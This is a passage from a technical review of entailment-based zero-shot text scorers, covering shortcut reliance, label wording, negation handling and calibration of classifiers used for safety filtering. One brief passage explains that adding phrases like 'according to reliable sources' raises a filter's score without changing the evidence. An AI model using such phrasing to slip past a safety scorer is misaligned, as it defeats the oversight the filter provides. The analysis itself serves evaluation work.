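*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the most careful of these studies, separates clues that exist in the data from clues that a model uses. A language model proposed surface patterns that might give away the answer, and wrote each as a short piece of code that checks whether a sentence pair has the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in two separate samples of MultiNLI. Another language model then edited sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the edit lowers the probability the classifier gives the associated label, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

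By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, which included word overlap and negation. RoBERTa, a model with the same design but better pretraining, relied on six. It didn't rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used, so better pretraining seems to remove some shortcuts and leave others. Retraining with the confirmed patterns balanced across labels raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points.

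Both models date from before 2020, though, and ELECTRA-Small is also old. The strongest entailment models in BTZSC use DeBERTa-v3, which may well depend less on word overlap. But its high rate of false alarms on threats shows that something other than the named property still strongly affects its scores.

### How much entailment training contributes

If shortcuts explain much of a model's success, training on entailment may add less to classification than its users assume. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* by using BERT without entailment training. BERT's original training included next sentence prediction, a task in which it had to predict whether one passage came directly after another. Ma and colleagues used that output as the score, with the same texts and hypotheses they gave the entailment models.

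The untrained version did surprisingly well. With the hypothesis placed before the text, it scored 53.1% on ten topics, against 49.1% for the best version trained on MultiNLI. It also scored higher on film reviews (79.7% against 67.5%) and on requests to a voice assistant (81.3% against 77.6%). Entailment training helped on emotions and disaster situations, but every model did badly there, with best F1 scores of 24.7 and 37.2 out of 100, respectively.

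The results on film reviews also show a bias from the label words. The hypotheses were "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible", and all the entailment models tended to classify negative reviews as positive. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because "great" is far more common than "terrible" in the models' training data.

They also trained BERT on MultiNLI five times with different settings and random seeds. All five versions got between 90.0% and 90.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the ten topics ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%, so a high MultiNLI score doesn't guarantee accuracy on topics. In another experiment, they shuffled the words of each input at random. The MultiNLI model's topic accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 2.7 on another, while its accuracy on film reviews fell by 6.4 points. Word order therefore contributed nothing to its accuracy on topics, even though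 shuffling changed almost half of its individual answers on one of the datasets.

BERT-large without further training averaged only 0.30 in BTZSC, but this doesn't contradict the finding about untrained models, because Aarab's experiment measured something different. Aarab compared numerical representations of the text and the label, and didn't use BERT's predictions about sentence pairs.

BTZSC allows a fairer modern comparison between two models that both start from ModernBERT-base, a 2024 encoder with 149 million parameters. One was trained on entailment and the other, a reranker, on relevance. The reranker had the better average (0.58 against 0.53) and scored much higher on intent and emotion. However, the entailment model had higher mean recall on all six toxicity datasets, including 0.78 against 0.54 for general insults. Entailment training seems to help with judging what a comment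 does, and relevance training with choosing among many subjects. This is only one pair of models, and their training data differed in amount as well as kind.

### Asserting a property and having it

A better entailment model would make fewer shortcut errors, but even a perfect one could score a text wrongly. Entailment is about what follows if the premise is true, so the model has to accept what a text says about itself, even though whether the text has a property often doesn't depend on that.

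An entailment model can score a text higher for claiming a property than for having it. Suppose the hypothesis is "This text is well sourced" and the text is "This claim is well sourced: everybody in town knows that the mayor took bribes." Anyone who accepts the text as true should accept that the claim is well sourced, so "entailment" is a reasonable answer, even though the only source cited is gossip. Now suppose the text is "The mayor accepted three payments from the builder in 2019, according to the court's judgment." This text cites a source but doesn't say that it is well sourced, so a model that follows the rules of the task could easily label it "neutral" and give it a lower score than the first text.

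Phishing is an extreme case because a phishing email has to misrepresent what it is. In the Contoso example, the text is presented as a routine message from a real company, and the evidence against it is an unstated mismatch between two addresses. To notice the mismatch, a reader has to inspect the text for signs of deception, whereas entailment is judged by assuming the text is true.

For some properties, the distinction hardly matters. A review containing "I loved every minute" expresses a positive opinion by stating it, and an article that discusses football at length is about football. Entailment models should handle such properties best, and in BTZSC they do best on sentiment. The distinction matters more for grounding, which depends on a source outside the text, and for harm, which depends on what readers do with the text. Anger falls in between. One of the Typedbench customers writes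 "Unbelievable. Every single time." and never mentions being angry, while another customer could calmly write "I was angry last week, but your colleague fixed it."

The accuracy figures support this explanation but don't prove it. Sentiment words are also common in the training data, which could produce the same pattern. Bart-large-mnli flagged nearly every comment as a threat, including many that presumably neither made nor mentioned one, so confusing assertion with possession can't be the main cause of that failure.

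A text can also mention a property without asserting it. "If this report were well sourced, we would publish it" does not entail that the report is well sourced. HANS gives some indirect evidence of how real models handle such cases, because it includes conditionals. For premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected the if-clause ("The doctor resigned") 49% of the time, which is about chance. It never rejected the main clause ("The lawyer danced"), which doesn't follow either. A BERT-based scorer could therefore treat a hypothetical statement about a text as a fact about it. Newer models may do better, but they would still be right to accept a direct assertion.

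The strict meaning of entailment also makes some scores too low. Ma and colleagues describe a request to a voice assistant that a model trained on MultiNLI scored low because the text didn't directly imply the word "restaurant". They point out that the low score is correct for inference, even though the classification task needed a different answer.

If a safety filter's scorer rewards text for claiming to have a property, a writer can raise the score for "well sourced" just by adding "according to reliable sources", without changing the evidence. A chatbot can do the same without any intent to deceive, because such confident phrases are common in the text it was trained on.

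### Whether broader training data solves the problem

These failures may come partly from narrow training data, and newer models learn from much more than photo captions and travel guides. Aarab found that models trained on five entailment datasets scored about 6 points higher on average than two older models, bart-large-mnli and nli-roberta-base, whose training data came only from SNLI and MultiNLI. The additional data included ANLI, which people wrote to fool existing models.

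However, most of the newer models also start from better encoders, so the data can't explain all of the improvement. In a closer comparison, nli-roberta-base and a model of similar size that starts from BERT and uses the five datasets both averaged 0.49. The broader data may still have helped, since BERT is generally a weaker starting point than RoBERTa, and the BERT model did better on insults (0.76 against 0.54), sexism (0.43 against 0.18) and threats (0.26 against 0.14). But it did worse on emotion and on toxicity overall, and its score on threats was still very poor.

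Removing shortcuts doesn't reliably improve classification either. Ma and colleagues applied three methods for making models less dependent on word overlap. All three worked as intended, raising accuracy on HANS from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%. The resulting models did slightly worse than the original at classifying topics and voice requests. Accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points on film reviews, and by up to 9 points on disaster situations, where it had been very low. So a higher score on an inference test is weak evidence that a model will classify better.

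More entailment data also can't train a model to discount what a text says about itself, because every such dataset is labelled on the assumption that the premise is true. The classification datasets that Laurer and colleagues added can, because they include texts that annotators labelled as toxic or biased whether or not the texts mentioned toxicity or bias. These labels give a model direct evidence about which texts have the property. This is the best version of the reply, and the fine-tuned DistilBERT's perfect scores on Typedbench, including on phishing, support it.

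This remedy applies only to properties with labelled examples. People use zero-shot scorers when they lack such examples, and in those cases the score still depends on the rules of entailment, which favour what the text asserts.

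## How the wording of the label changes the result

Users of a zero-shot scorer can specify what to measure only through the hypothesis. They can change its template, for example from "This text is harmful" to "This message is harmful", swap the label for a synonym, such as "damaging", or change the definition of the property, for example to "This text explains how to hurt someone". A reliable scorer should return about the same score for a new template or a true synonym, because the meaning is the same, but the score should change with a new definition.

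Rewording a label can easily change the definition by accident. *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification than Target-Language Prompts* (2024) uses both "This text expresses anger" and "This person feels anger" as templates, but a novelist can write an angry speech without feeling angry. *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023), a study of generative language models, took synonyms for "offensive" from an online thesaurus, including "hateful", "toxic" and "abusive". A crude joke can be offensive without being hateful, so a model that scores it differently under the two words may be right. If you can easily find a text that fits one word but not the other, the two aren't synonyms for this purpose.

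Cloudflare gives an example in which adding one word to a topic description changes which prompts it matches. "Financial advice" matches both "Should I invest my savings in index funds?" and "Our finance team just finished the Q3 report." "Seeking financial advice" matches only the first, because it specifies what the user wants as well as the subject. Cloudflare therefore recommends verb phrases of three to six words. The example has only two prompts and no accuracy figures, and Cloudflare describes its model only as a zero-shot classifier, so it may not be an entailment model.

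Cloudflare's classifier also ignores part of some descriptions. If a customer enters "Toyota, Ford, Audi, BMW", it checks only for Toyota, and removing the commas doesn't help. The customer may well believe the filter covers all four.

### Equivalent wordings on entailment models

Some studies have found that wording hardly matters. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, used an entailment model to decide whether tweets and sentences from congressional newsletters supported Donald Trump. The nine hypotheses combined three ways of naming the writer ("the author of this text", "the person who wrote this text" and "the author of this document") with three verbs ("supports", "is pro" and "approves of"). Accuracy stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. In *Template-based Approach to Zero-shot Intent Recognition*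 (2022), the best and worst templates for recognising what a user wants differed by about 2%, although those models had been trained on similar requests, which probably made them less sensitive to the template.

*Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) tested four entailment models on hateful and offensive text, and changing the verb in the template moved the average F1 by about 20 points. The best template also varied by model, with three different templates coming out best across the four models, so a wording that suits one model may not work as well if you switch to another.

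*Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* (2023) reports the most extreme case. The task was to identify how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related, with a hypothesis for each possible relation. An entailment model based on BART scored 51.4 and 49.7 out of 100 with two carefully written sets of hypotheses. With two sets built from the label names alone, it scored 42.0 and 4.4. A RoBERTa model scored 50.1 with the best set and 19.6 with the worst.

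These results are compatible. Burnham's nine sentences are all natural English and differ by a few words, whereas sentences assembled from label names are often awkward or ambiguous. Support for a named politician is also a fairly concrete property that tweets often state outright. The safest conclusion is that small edits to a clear sentence usually matter little for a concrete property but may matter more for an abstract one.

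*Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (Alfayez and Binkhonain, 2026) also suggests that no single style of label is best. It tested seven sets of labels on four entailment models and seven collections of text, such as app reviews and code comments. The labels ranged from the single word "positive" to a description listing 26 words suggested by ChatGPT, like "glee" and "jubilation". An older DeBERTa model with one-word labels had the best macro F1 on three collections. A newer, larger DeBERTa model with phrases like "An app review with positive sentiment" did best on two others, and this combination ranked first overall. The long lists of synonyms never came first.

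Rewording a label can also change many individual predictions even when overall accuracy stays similar. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) used a language model to write five rewordings of each hypothesis that kept its meaning, and gave them to BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that on inference data from sources other than MultiNLI, rewording changed the predicted class for an average of 23.7% of the pairs and switched it to the logically opposite class for 15.8%. Part of this data came from the deliberately difficult ANLI, so ordinary text may produce fewer changes. Some of the machine-written rewordings may also have altered the meaning slightly.

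*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) explains that rewording can change predictions while barely affecting accuracy if it corrects about as many errors as it introduces. In its experiments, predictions were more likely to change if they were initially wrong. RoBERTa changed only 5.5% of the predictions it had initially got right. A text whose score varies a lot between wordings is therefore a good candidate for human review.

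Comparisons between models usually use a single wording. Aarab tested all 38 models with one fixed template per dataset, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is {label}". This treats the models equally, but if changing the verb can move F1 by 20 points, another template could easily reverse the order of two models that are a few points apart.

### Wording effects in typed decision models

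The most careful recent measurements were made on typed decision models, which may respond to wording differently from entailment models. Sharma and colleagues wrote six versions of the rule for a support ticket's priority, all with the same points for urgency, anger and customer tier. The table shows each model's lowest and highest accuracy across the six versions, and how often its answer changed between versions.

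| Model | Accuracy across wordings | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (hosted) | 71% to 95% | 21% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 48% to 66% | 34% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 38% to 53% | 29% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 24% to 36% | 35% |
| Laya, English version | 22% to 37% | 40% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 35% to 41% | 29% |

Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points, the most of any model here. The two Laya encoders varied by only 15 and 7 points, but they weren't more reliable. Their answers changed more often than Jev's, and their accuracy had little room to fall because it was barely higher than that of always giving the most common priority.

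The effect of wording also depends on the question. Jev was right about the urgency of every phishing email under every wording, and its accuracy on whether an email was phishing stayed between 98% and nearly 100%. The English version of Laya ranged from 49% to 75% on whether an email was phishing. Urgency has an obvious cue in the text, but the model has to apply a rule to judge ticket priority. Judging abstract properties like harm is probably more like judging priority.

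Sharma and colleagues tested only one entailment model, bart-large-mnli, and gave it only one wording per question, so their benchmark can't show how sensitive entailment models are to wording.

### Changing the definition

Evidence so far suggests that replacing an ambiguous label with a precise definition may not help, because entailment models don't seem to handle definitions well. *EpiLens* (2026) used a DeBERTa entailment model to sort epidemiology papers by their titles and abstracts, with hypotheses of the form "This paper is about {label}." Replacing the label names with one-sentence definitions from the project's coding rules lowered the scores on most tasks. A more specific template, about the data a paper uses, didn't help either. The model still missed papers using traditional data and assigned the other labels too often. The lack of full texts may explain some of the errors,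 but not why definitions did worse than names.

Laya had the same problem in *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), which tried four versions of a yes/no question on 66 customer phone calls. The version with the most detailed definition gave the worst results (F1 0.17, AUROC 0.61), and a two-sentence version gave the best (F1 0.47, AUROC 0.73). These figures are very uncertain because only 17 of the calls were positive. The model found 2 of them with the detailed version and 9 with the short one. All four versions did far worse than an encoder trained for the task, which had an F1 of 0.82.

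A different definition can also raise accuracy, though sometimes for the wrong reason. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) classified 900 Reddit comments about three false claims by whether each comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. They tested one entailment model, bart-large-mnli, and six generative language models (three versions of Llama and three commercial systems). Each model received either three general labels, such as "spreads misinformation", or six labels written for the specific claim. For a claim about who owns California's water, these included "outrage", "endorse" and "fact-check".

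The new labels raised bart-large-mnli's macro F1 on the water claim from 0.31 to 0.54. The gain was only 0.03 on the claim about bleach as a cure for COVID-19 and 0.00 on the claim about a man's alleged gang tattoos. Among the generative models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.38 to 0.65 on the water claim, while the largest Llama model fell from 0.45 to 0.43.

"Outrage" and "spreading misinformation" are different properties, so this is not a test of synonyms. A reader can be outraged that people keep repeating a false claim. But the annotation guidelines for the water claim listed public outrage and anger at billionaires among the signs of belief, so the new label matched what the annotators had looked for. Lee and colleagues also wrote the new labels after studying the annotated comments and tested them on those same comments, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be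 on new ones.

Grammar may also explain part of the gain. The template for bart-large-mnli was "This text is about" followed by the label. With the general labels, this gives "This text is about spreads misinformation", which is ungrammatical, while "This text is about outrage" is a normal sentence. Even a corrected version, "This text is about spreading misinformation", would fit a comment that complains about misinformation better than one that spreads it. It therefore helps to read the complete hypothesis when changing a label.

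### Negated labels

Comparing a label's scores with those of its negation is a useful check, because logic determines how they should be related. If a model handles negation perfectly, any evidence for "This text is angry" should count equally against "This text is not angry". Negating the label then swaps the entailment and contradiction logits and leaves the neutral logit unchanged.

The scores for a label and its negation should add up to 1 if neutral is dropped, or to 1 minus the probability of neutral with the three-way formula. In the earlier example, "This text is grounded" had a contradiction probability of 0.04, so "This text is not grounded" should score 0.04 with the three-way formula. With neutral dropped, it should score 0.15, compared with 0.85 for the original label.

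Sharma and colleagues asked typed decision models whether a customer was angry, and then whether the customer was "calm, i.e. NOT expressing anger or hostility". The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Jev, the sum was off by about 0.015 on average. For the English version of Laya, it was off by 0.60.

Laya's accuracy figures show that it largely ignored the negation. The English version answered the original question correctly for 84% of tickets and the negated question correctly for 19%. A model that ignored the negation entirely would give the same answers to both questions, so it would get 16% on the negated one. The typed-decisions version got 90% on the original question and 28% on the negated one. Rephrasing the negated question without "not" ("Is the tone of this message free of anger?") lowered accuracy further, to 12% for the English version and 10% for the typed-decisions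 version. Jev handled the anger questions well, but its accuracy on phishing fell from 99% to 76% when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-step mechanism for handling negation. First, the model checks whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. If they don't, the answer is "unknown". If they do, the model compares their polarity, meaning whether each sentence affirms or denies the event. "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" describe the same event with opposite polarity, so the answer is "false". If the hypothesis is instead "John visited PlaceB", the events don't match, and the "not" should make no difference.

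Doan and colleagues write this as a product. Polarity is +1 for an affirmed event and −1 for a denied one, and a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0:

result = match × polarity of premise × polarity of hypothesis

A result of +1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means unknown.

Researchers tested the idea in two generative language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, by replacing part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. When both inputs had a matching event, swapping in the opposite polarity relation reversed the answer more than 99% of the time. They also tried to change an "unknown" answer to "true" or "false". Replacing only the matching part or only the polarity part worked at most 12.5% of the time, while replacing both worked 63% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the answer. This is good evidence that both the matching step and the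 polarity step affect the result.

The mechanism is less dependable on ordinary text. Doan and colleagues took 155 sentence pairs from MultiNLI and used four versions of each, with the negation in neither sentence, only the first, only the second, or both. Qwen3-8B got all four versions right for 55% of the pairs, and Phi-4 Mini did so for 18%.

Laya's errors look like those of a model that completes the matching step but skips the polarity step. It seems to detect that the ticket and the question are both about anger, and answers "yes" either way. This is a conjecture, since Doan and colleagues didn't study Laya or any other encoder. Entailment encoders may fail differently, through the shortcut that links negation words to contradiction.

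Unless a model passes the check, it's safer to score "harmful" alone than against "not harmful". An opposite such as "calm" can't fully replace "not angry", because a message can be neither calm nor angry. In *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, the label "neither" worked badly for posts in the neutral class, and "neutral speech" worked better.

### Treating wordings as questionnaire items

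You can write several equivalent wordings of a hypothesis, score the same texts with each, and compare the results before averaging them, so that the quirks of any one wording matter less. Psychologists do the same when they measure anxiety. They rarely rely on a single question, and instead ask about it in several ways, check that the answers agree, and add them up.

Suppose a company wants to know which chatbot answers give medical advice. Text A is "Take two tablets every six hours until the fever goes down." Text B is "A fever like yours usually passes within three days." Text C is "The clinic has moved to Mill Road." The scores below are invented.

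| Hypothesis | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text gives medical advice. | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| This message gives medical advice. | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| This text offers medical guidance. | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| The writer is advising someone about their health. | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

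The hypothesis about the writer gives lower scores than the others but ranks the texts in the same order as the two "medical advice" versions, so a lower threshold would largely correct for the difference. The "medical guidance" hypothesis is a more serious problem because it ranks B above A, which no threshold can fix. "Guidance" may cover general information about an illness, in which case it isn't really a synonym for "advice" and doesn't belong in the set.

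Spearman's rank correlation separates the two problems because it depends only on the order of the texts. It is 1 if two wordings rank the texts identically and −1 if the rankings are reversed. Here it is 1 between any two of the three wordings that agree, and 0.5 between "guidance" and each of the others. Three texts are far too few to judge a wording. A real check might use a few hundred, including plenty of borderline ones, because wordings will agree almost perfectly on obvious cases.

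With a threshold of 0.5, all four wordings flag A and none flags C. Three of the four flag B, which also has the widest range of scores. Giving only the average of 0.57 would hide this variation, so a report should also give the range.

If each wording has its own random errors, averaging reduces them. The Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory gives the reliability of an average of k wordings whose mean correlation with each other is r:

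reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, a single wording has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of four has a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. This raises the highest correlation the score can have with any other measure from about 0.71 to 0.89. Going from four wordings to eight raises reliability only to 0.89 and doubles the computation.

The formula assumes that the wordings are about equally good and that their errors are independent. Errors that all the wordings share don't average out. If words like "tablets" and "clinic" affect the scores for all four hypotheses in the table, those scores can agree very closely while measuring medical vocabulary instead of the intended property.

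Studies have combined wordings in several ways. *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification than Target-Language Prompts* averages the entailment probability over six synonyms for each emotion. *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* takes a majority vote across synonyms, and also tries assigning a category only if the results for all the synonyms agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so it is better suited to blocking messages automatically than to selecting them for review.

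### Choosing a wording without inflating the result

Users can reasonably try ten wordings and keep the best one, but its accuracy on the texts used to choose it will be too high. Suppose ten wordings are all really 80% accurate, and the user tests them on 100 labelled texts. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, or about 82% with 1,000 texts. In practice the wordings make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller.

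The solution is to choose the wording on one set of labelled texts and report its accuracy on another. Researchers don't always do this. Alfayez and Binkhonain identified the best combinations of model and labels on their complete datasets, then compared them with trained models on a tenth of the same data, which gives the zero-shot methods an advantage. They also report the comparison with the original labels, which is fairer.

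If there are too few labelled texts to split, researchers can instead report the results for every wording. *Clarify, Then Focus* does this: the best F1 was 0.47, but the average across the four wordings was only 0.36. Sharma and colleagues fixed their wordings before testing any model and report the median and range. Both approaches show readers what to expect from an untuned wording.

Burnham recommends running a sensitivity check whenever researchers use an entailment model, by writing synonymous hypotheses, classifying the data with each, and showing that the results don't depend on the phrasing. Burnham gives the same advice for prompts to generative models, and also recommends testing on a labelled sample.

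Comparing wordings can also test whether the conclusion drawn from the scores holds. Burnham repeated an earlier study of who played down the threat of COVID-19 on Twitter, using two differently worded sets of hypotheses. One set included the hypothesis that the author believed "masks are bad", and the other that the author "opposes wearing masks". On 300 labelled tweets, the Matthews correlations were 0.70 and 0.75. When Burnham applied both sets to about 863,000 tweets, the estimated effects of ideology and local death rates had the same direction and similar sizes. For a safety filter, the equivalent check is to count how many messages would be blocked under one wording and allowed under another.

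## Whether the score can be read as a probability

An entailment model's score for "This text is harmful" is at best the probability that annotators would say the text entails that sentence. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the text has an 80% chance of being harmful. A model can estimate the annotators' answers well and still be badly wrong about harm.

For the same chatbot answer, the three formulas gave "grounded" scores of 0.21, 0.85 and 0.62, so at most one of these scores can be the probability that the answer is grounded. Even the three-way score should match the frequency of crowdworkers' labels only on pairs similar to those in the training data.

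Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured how far this carries over to new text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, the photo-caption corpus, and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. On SNLI the average gap was 2.5 percentage points for BERT and 1.9 for RoBERTa. On the more varied text of MultiNLI it rose to 7.0 and 3.6, still below the 12.8 of an older network without pretraining. This test changed only the text. Crowdworkers still supplied the answers, and the question was still whether one sentence followed from another, whereas scoring texts for harm changes the question too.

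Comparisons of entailment models on new labels mostly report accuracy or F1, and Sharma and colleagues give only accuracy for bart-large-mnli. Accuracy can still reveal extreme miscalibration. In Aarab's results, the same model apparently labeled about 96% of comments as threats when about 4% were. If it used that label only for scores above 0.5, its average score was at least 0.48, about 44 percentage points or more above the actual share of threats.

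### What 0.8 means when annotators disagree

A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of annotators would choose "entailment", or that there is an 80% chance that most of them would. The difference matters because annotators often disagree.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected up to 50 ratings for each of about 500 sentence pairs, on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster around a different answer, so collecting more ratings would not have produced a consensus. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

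In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory because long texts are also more tiring to rate. It is still a bad sign for scoring chatbot answers, which are often at least a paragraph long.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 labels for each of about 3,100 pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators had said this entails that she is listening to music, but 93 of the new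 100 chose neutral. Other pairs stayed split, such as one about whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", for which 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

The models' probabilities matched these splits poorly. On the MultiNLI pairs, none of the nine models came closer to the human proportions than a rule that gives each label a probability of one third. The models beat that rule on the SNLI pairs, but a second group of people came much closer to the human proportions than the models did. The models are old and the pairs were unusually contentious, so the typical mismatch is probably smaller.

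Disagreement also undermines the usual measure of calibration, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues point out in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). Suppose 70% of readers would call each of 100 texts harmful, and a model gives every text a score of 0.7. The model matches the readers exactly, but the majority label is "harmful" every time, so the model is 70% confident and 100% accurate, and the standard measure gives an error of 0.30. On the SNLI part of Nie and colleagues' data, a hypothetical classifier that returned the exact human proportions had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14.

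The majority vote causes this problem. If you checked each text against one randomly chosen annotator instead, 70% of the labels would be "harmful" and the model would be perfectly calibrated. A team therefore has to decide what a score of 0.8 should mean before it measures anything. If a written policy settles whether a text is allowed, there is a right answer, which a majority or an expert can estimate. For offensiveness, the share of people who take offence is arguably the property itself, and estimating it takes several labels per text.

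### Expected calibration error and the null ECE

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups items into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of items that turned out positive or correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |observed share − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 messages score about 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are harmful, while the other 40 score about 0.2 and 10 of them (25%) are harmful. The gaps between score and harmful rate are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This version uses the probability of "harmful". Many studies instead use the probability of the answer the model scores highest and count how often that answer is correct, which can give a different result for the same model.

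Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets an ECE of zero. Of 20 messages that score 0.8, 16 should be harmful on average, but 14 or 18 wouldn't be surprising. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between the score and the fraction that are harmful. With 500 messages, the average gap is about 0.014. These gaps don't cancel out across bins, because the formula ignores their signs.

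Sharma and colleagues correct for this in Typedbench with a null ECE, the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on a sample of the same size. They keep the model's confidences, generate random outcomes as if every confidence were exactly right, compute the ECE, and average it over 200 repetitions. With 500 items, the null ECE ranged from 0.002 for questions with near-certain answers to 0.049 for questions where the probability was spread widely. An ECE of 0.04 could therefore be consistent with perfect calibration on one question and indicate poor calibration on another.

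### Calibration of typed decision models

Dividing the ECE by its null gives a ratio that averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance. The table shows this ratio for four of the six typed decision models in Typedbench, and whether each model was over- or under-confident. "Mixed" means that the errors had no clear overall direction.

| Model | Ticket priority | Urgency of email | Whether it is phishing | Kind of attack |
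|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2, under | 1.9, under | 4.3, under | 1.8, under |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 2.8, under | 4.6, under | 3.4, under | 2.3, under |
| Laya, English version | 3.3, over | 4.3, mixed | 2.7, over | 5.4, under |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 1.3, within chance | 4.0, under | 7.0, over | 10.2, under |

Almost every combination of model and question exceeded its null. The only ratio here within the range of chance is for a Laya model that did barely better than always naming the most common priority, so its low confidence was justified. Both Laya models were over-confident on one question about an email and under-confident on another about the same email, so a single correction for the whole model would make one of the two worse.

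Jev was under-confident on all four questions, but over-confident when the text left the answer open. Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's tier from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model should have given each level about 0.5, but the one Jev scored higher received 0.89 on average.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 37 public datasets. On the 22 that asked it to choose among options, its median ECE was only 0.028, but it was over-confident on 20. The labels may explain why Jev was under-confident on Typedbench and over-confident here. Typedbench computes its answers from rules, so a strong model can be right nearly every time, and any lower confidence counts as under-confidence. Human labels contain mistakes and disagreements that limit any model's accuracy.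 Jev's largest calibration error, 0.279, was on a dataset that took its emotion labels from hashtags. Whether Jev is calibrated therefore depends on who or what supplied the labels, as well as on the model.

### Acting on the probabilities

Probabilities are useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 2 per level for giving a ticket too low a priority and 1 per level for giving it too high a priority. A model assigns 0.6 to priority 2 and 0.4 to priority 3, which is more urgent. Choosing 2 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while choosing 3 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so 3 is the better choice even though 2 is more likely. But if the model is under-confident, and 2 is really right 90% of the time, the expected penalties are 0.2 and 0.9, and 2 is the better choice.

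Sharma and colleagues found that this happens in practice. With these costs, taking Jev's top answer cost 1,080 per 10,000 decisions, and choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost raised that to 2,300. The same switch raised the cost for the largest Kev model from 4,780 to 7,960, but lowered it for the 4-billion-parameter Kev model from 8,980 to 5,000. The 4-billion-parameter model's top answers were wrong so often that hedging towards a higher priority lowered the cost even with imperfect probabilities.

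For phishing, they counted a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The best rule is then to flag any email with a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500. The extra loss is less certain here than for priority, because it came from a single email template. Still, Jev's top answers on this question were almost always right, which shows why accuracy near 0.5 is little evidence that a threshold near 0.05 will work. Anyone planning to use such a threshold should test the resulting decisions on labelled examples.

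### How the base rate changes the meaning of a score

A calibrated score can become badly miscalibrated when the property gets rarer. Suppose a team tests a scorer on a set where half the messages are harmful, and 90% of the messages that score 0.9 are harmful. If the team then applies the scorer to traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, the share of harmful messages among those that score 0.9 may be far below 90%.

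The calculation is easiest in odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds of a harmful message were 1 to 1 in the test set but are 1 to 99 in the traffic, so the new odds are 9 to 99. A message in the traffic that scores 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.083, or about one in twelve, of being harmful.

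| Share of messages that are harmful | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.9 | Score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

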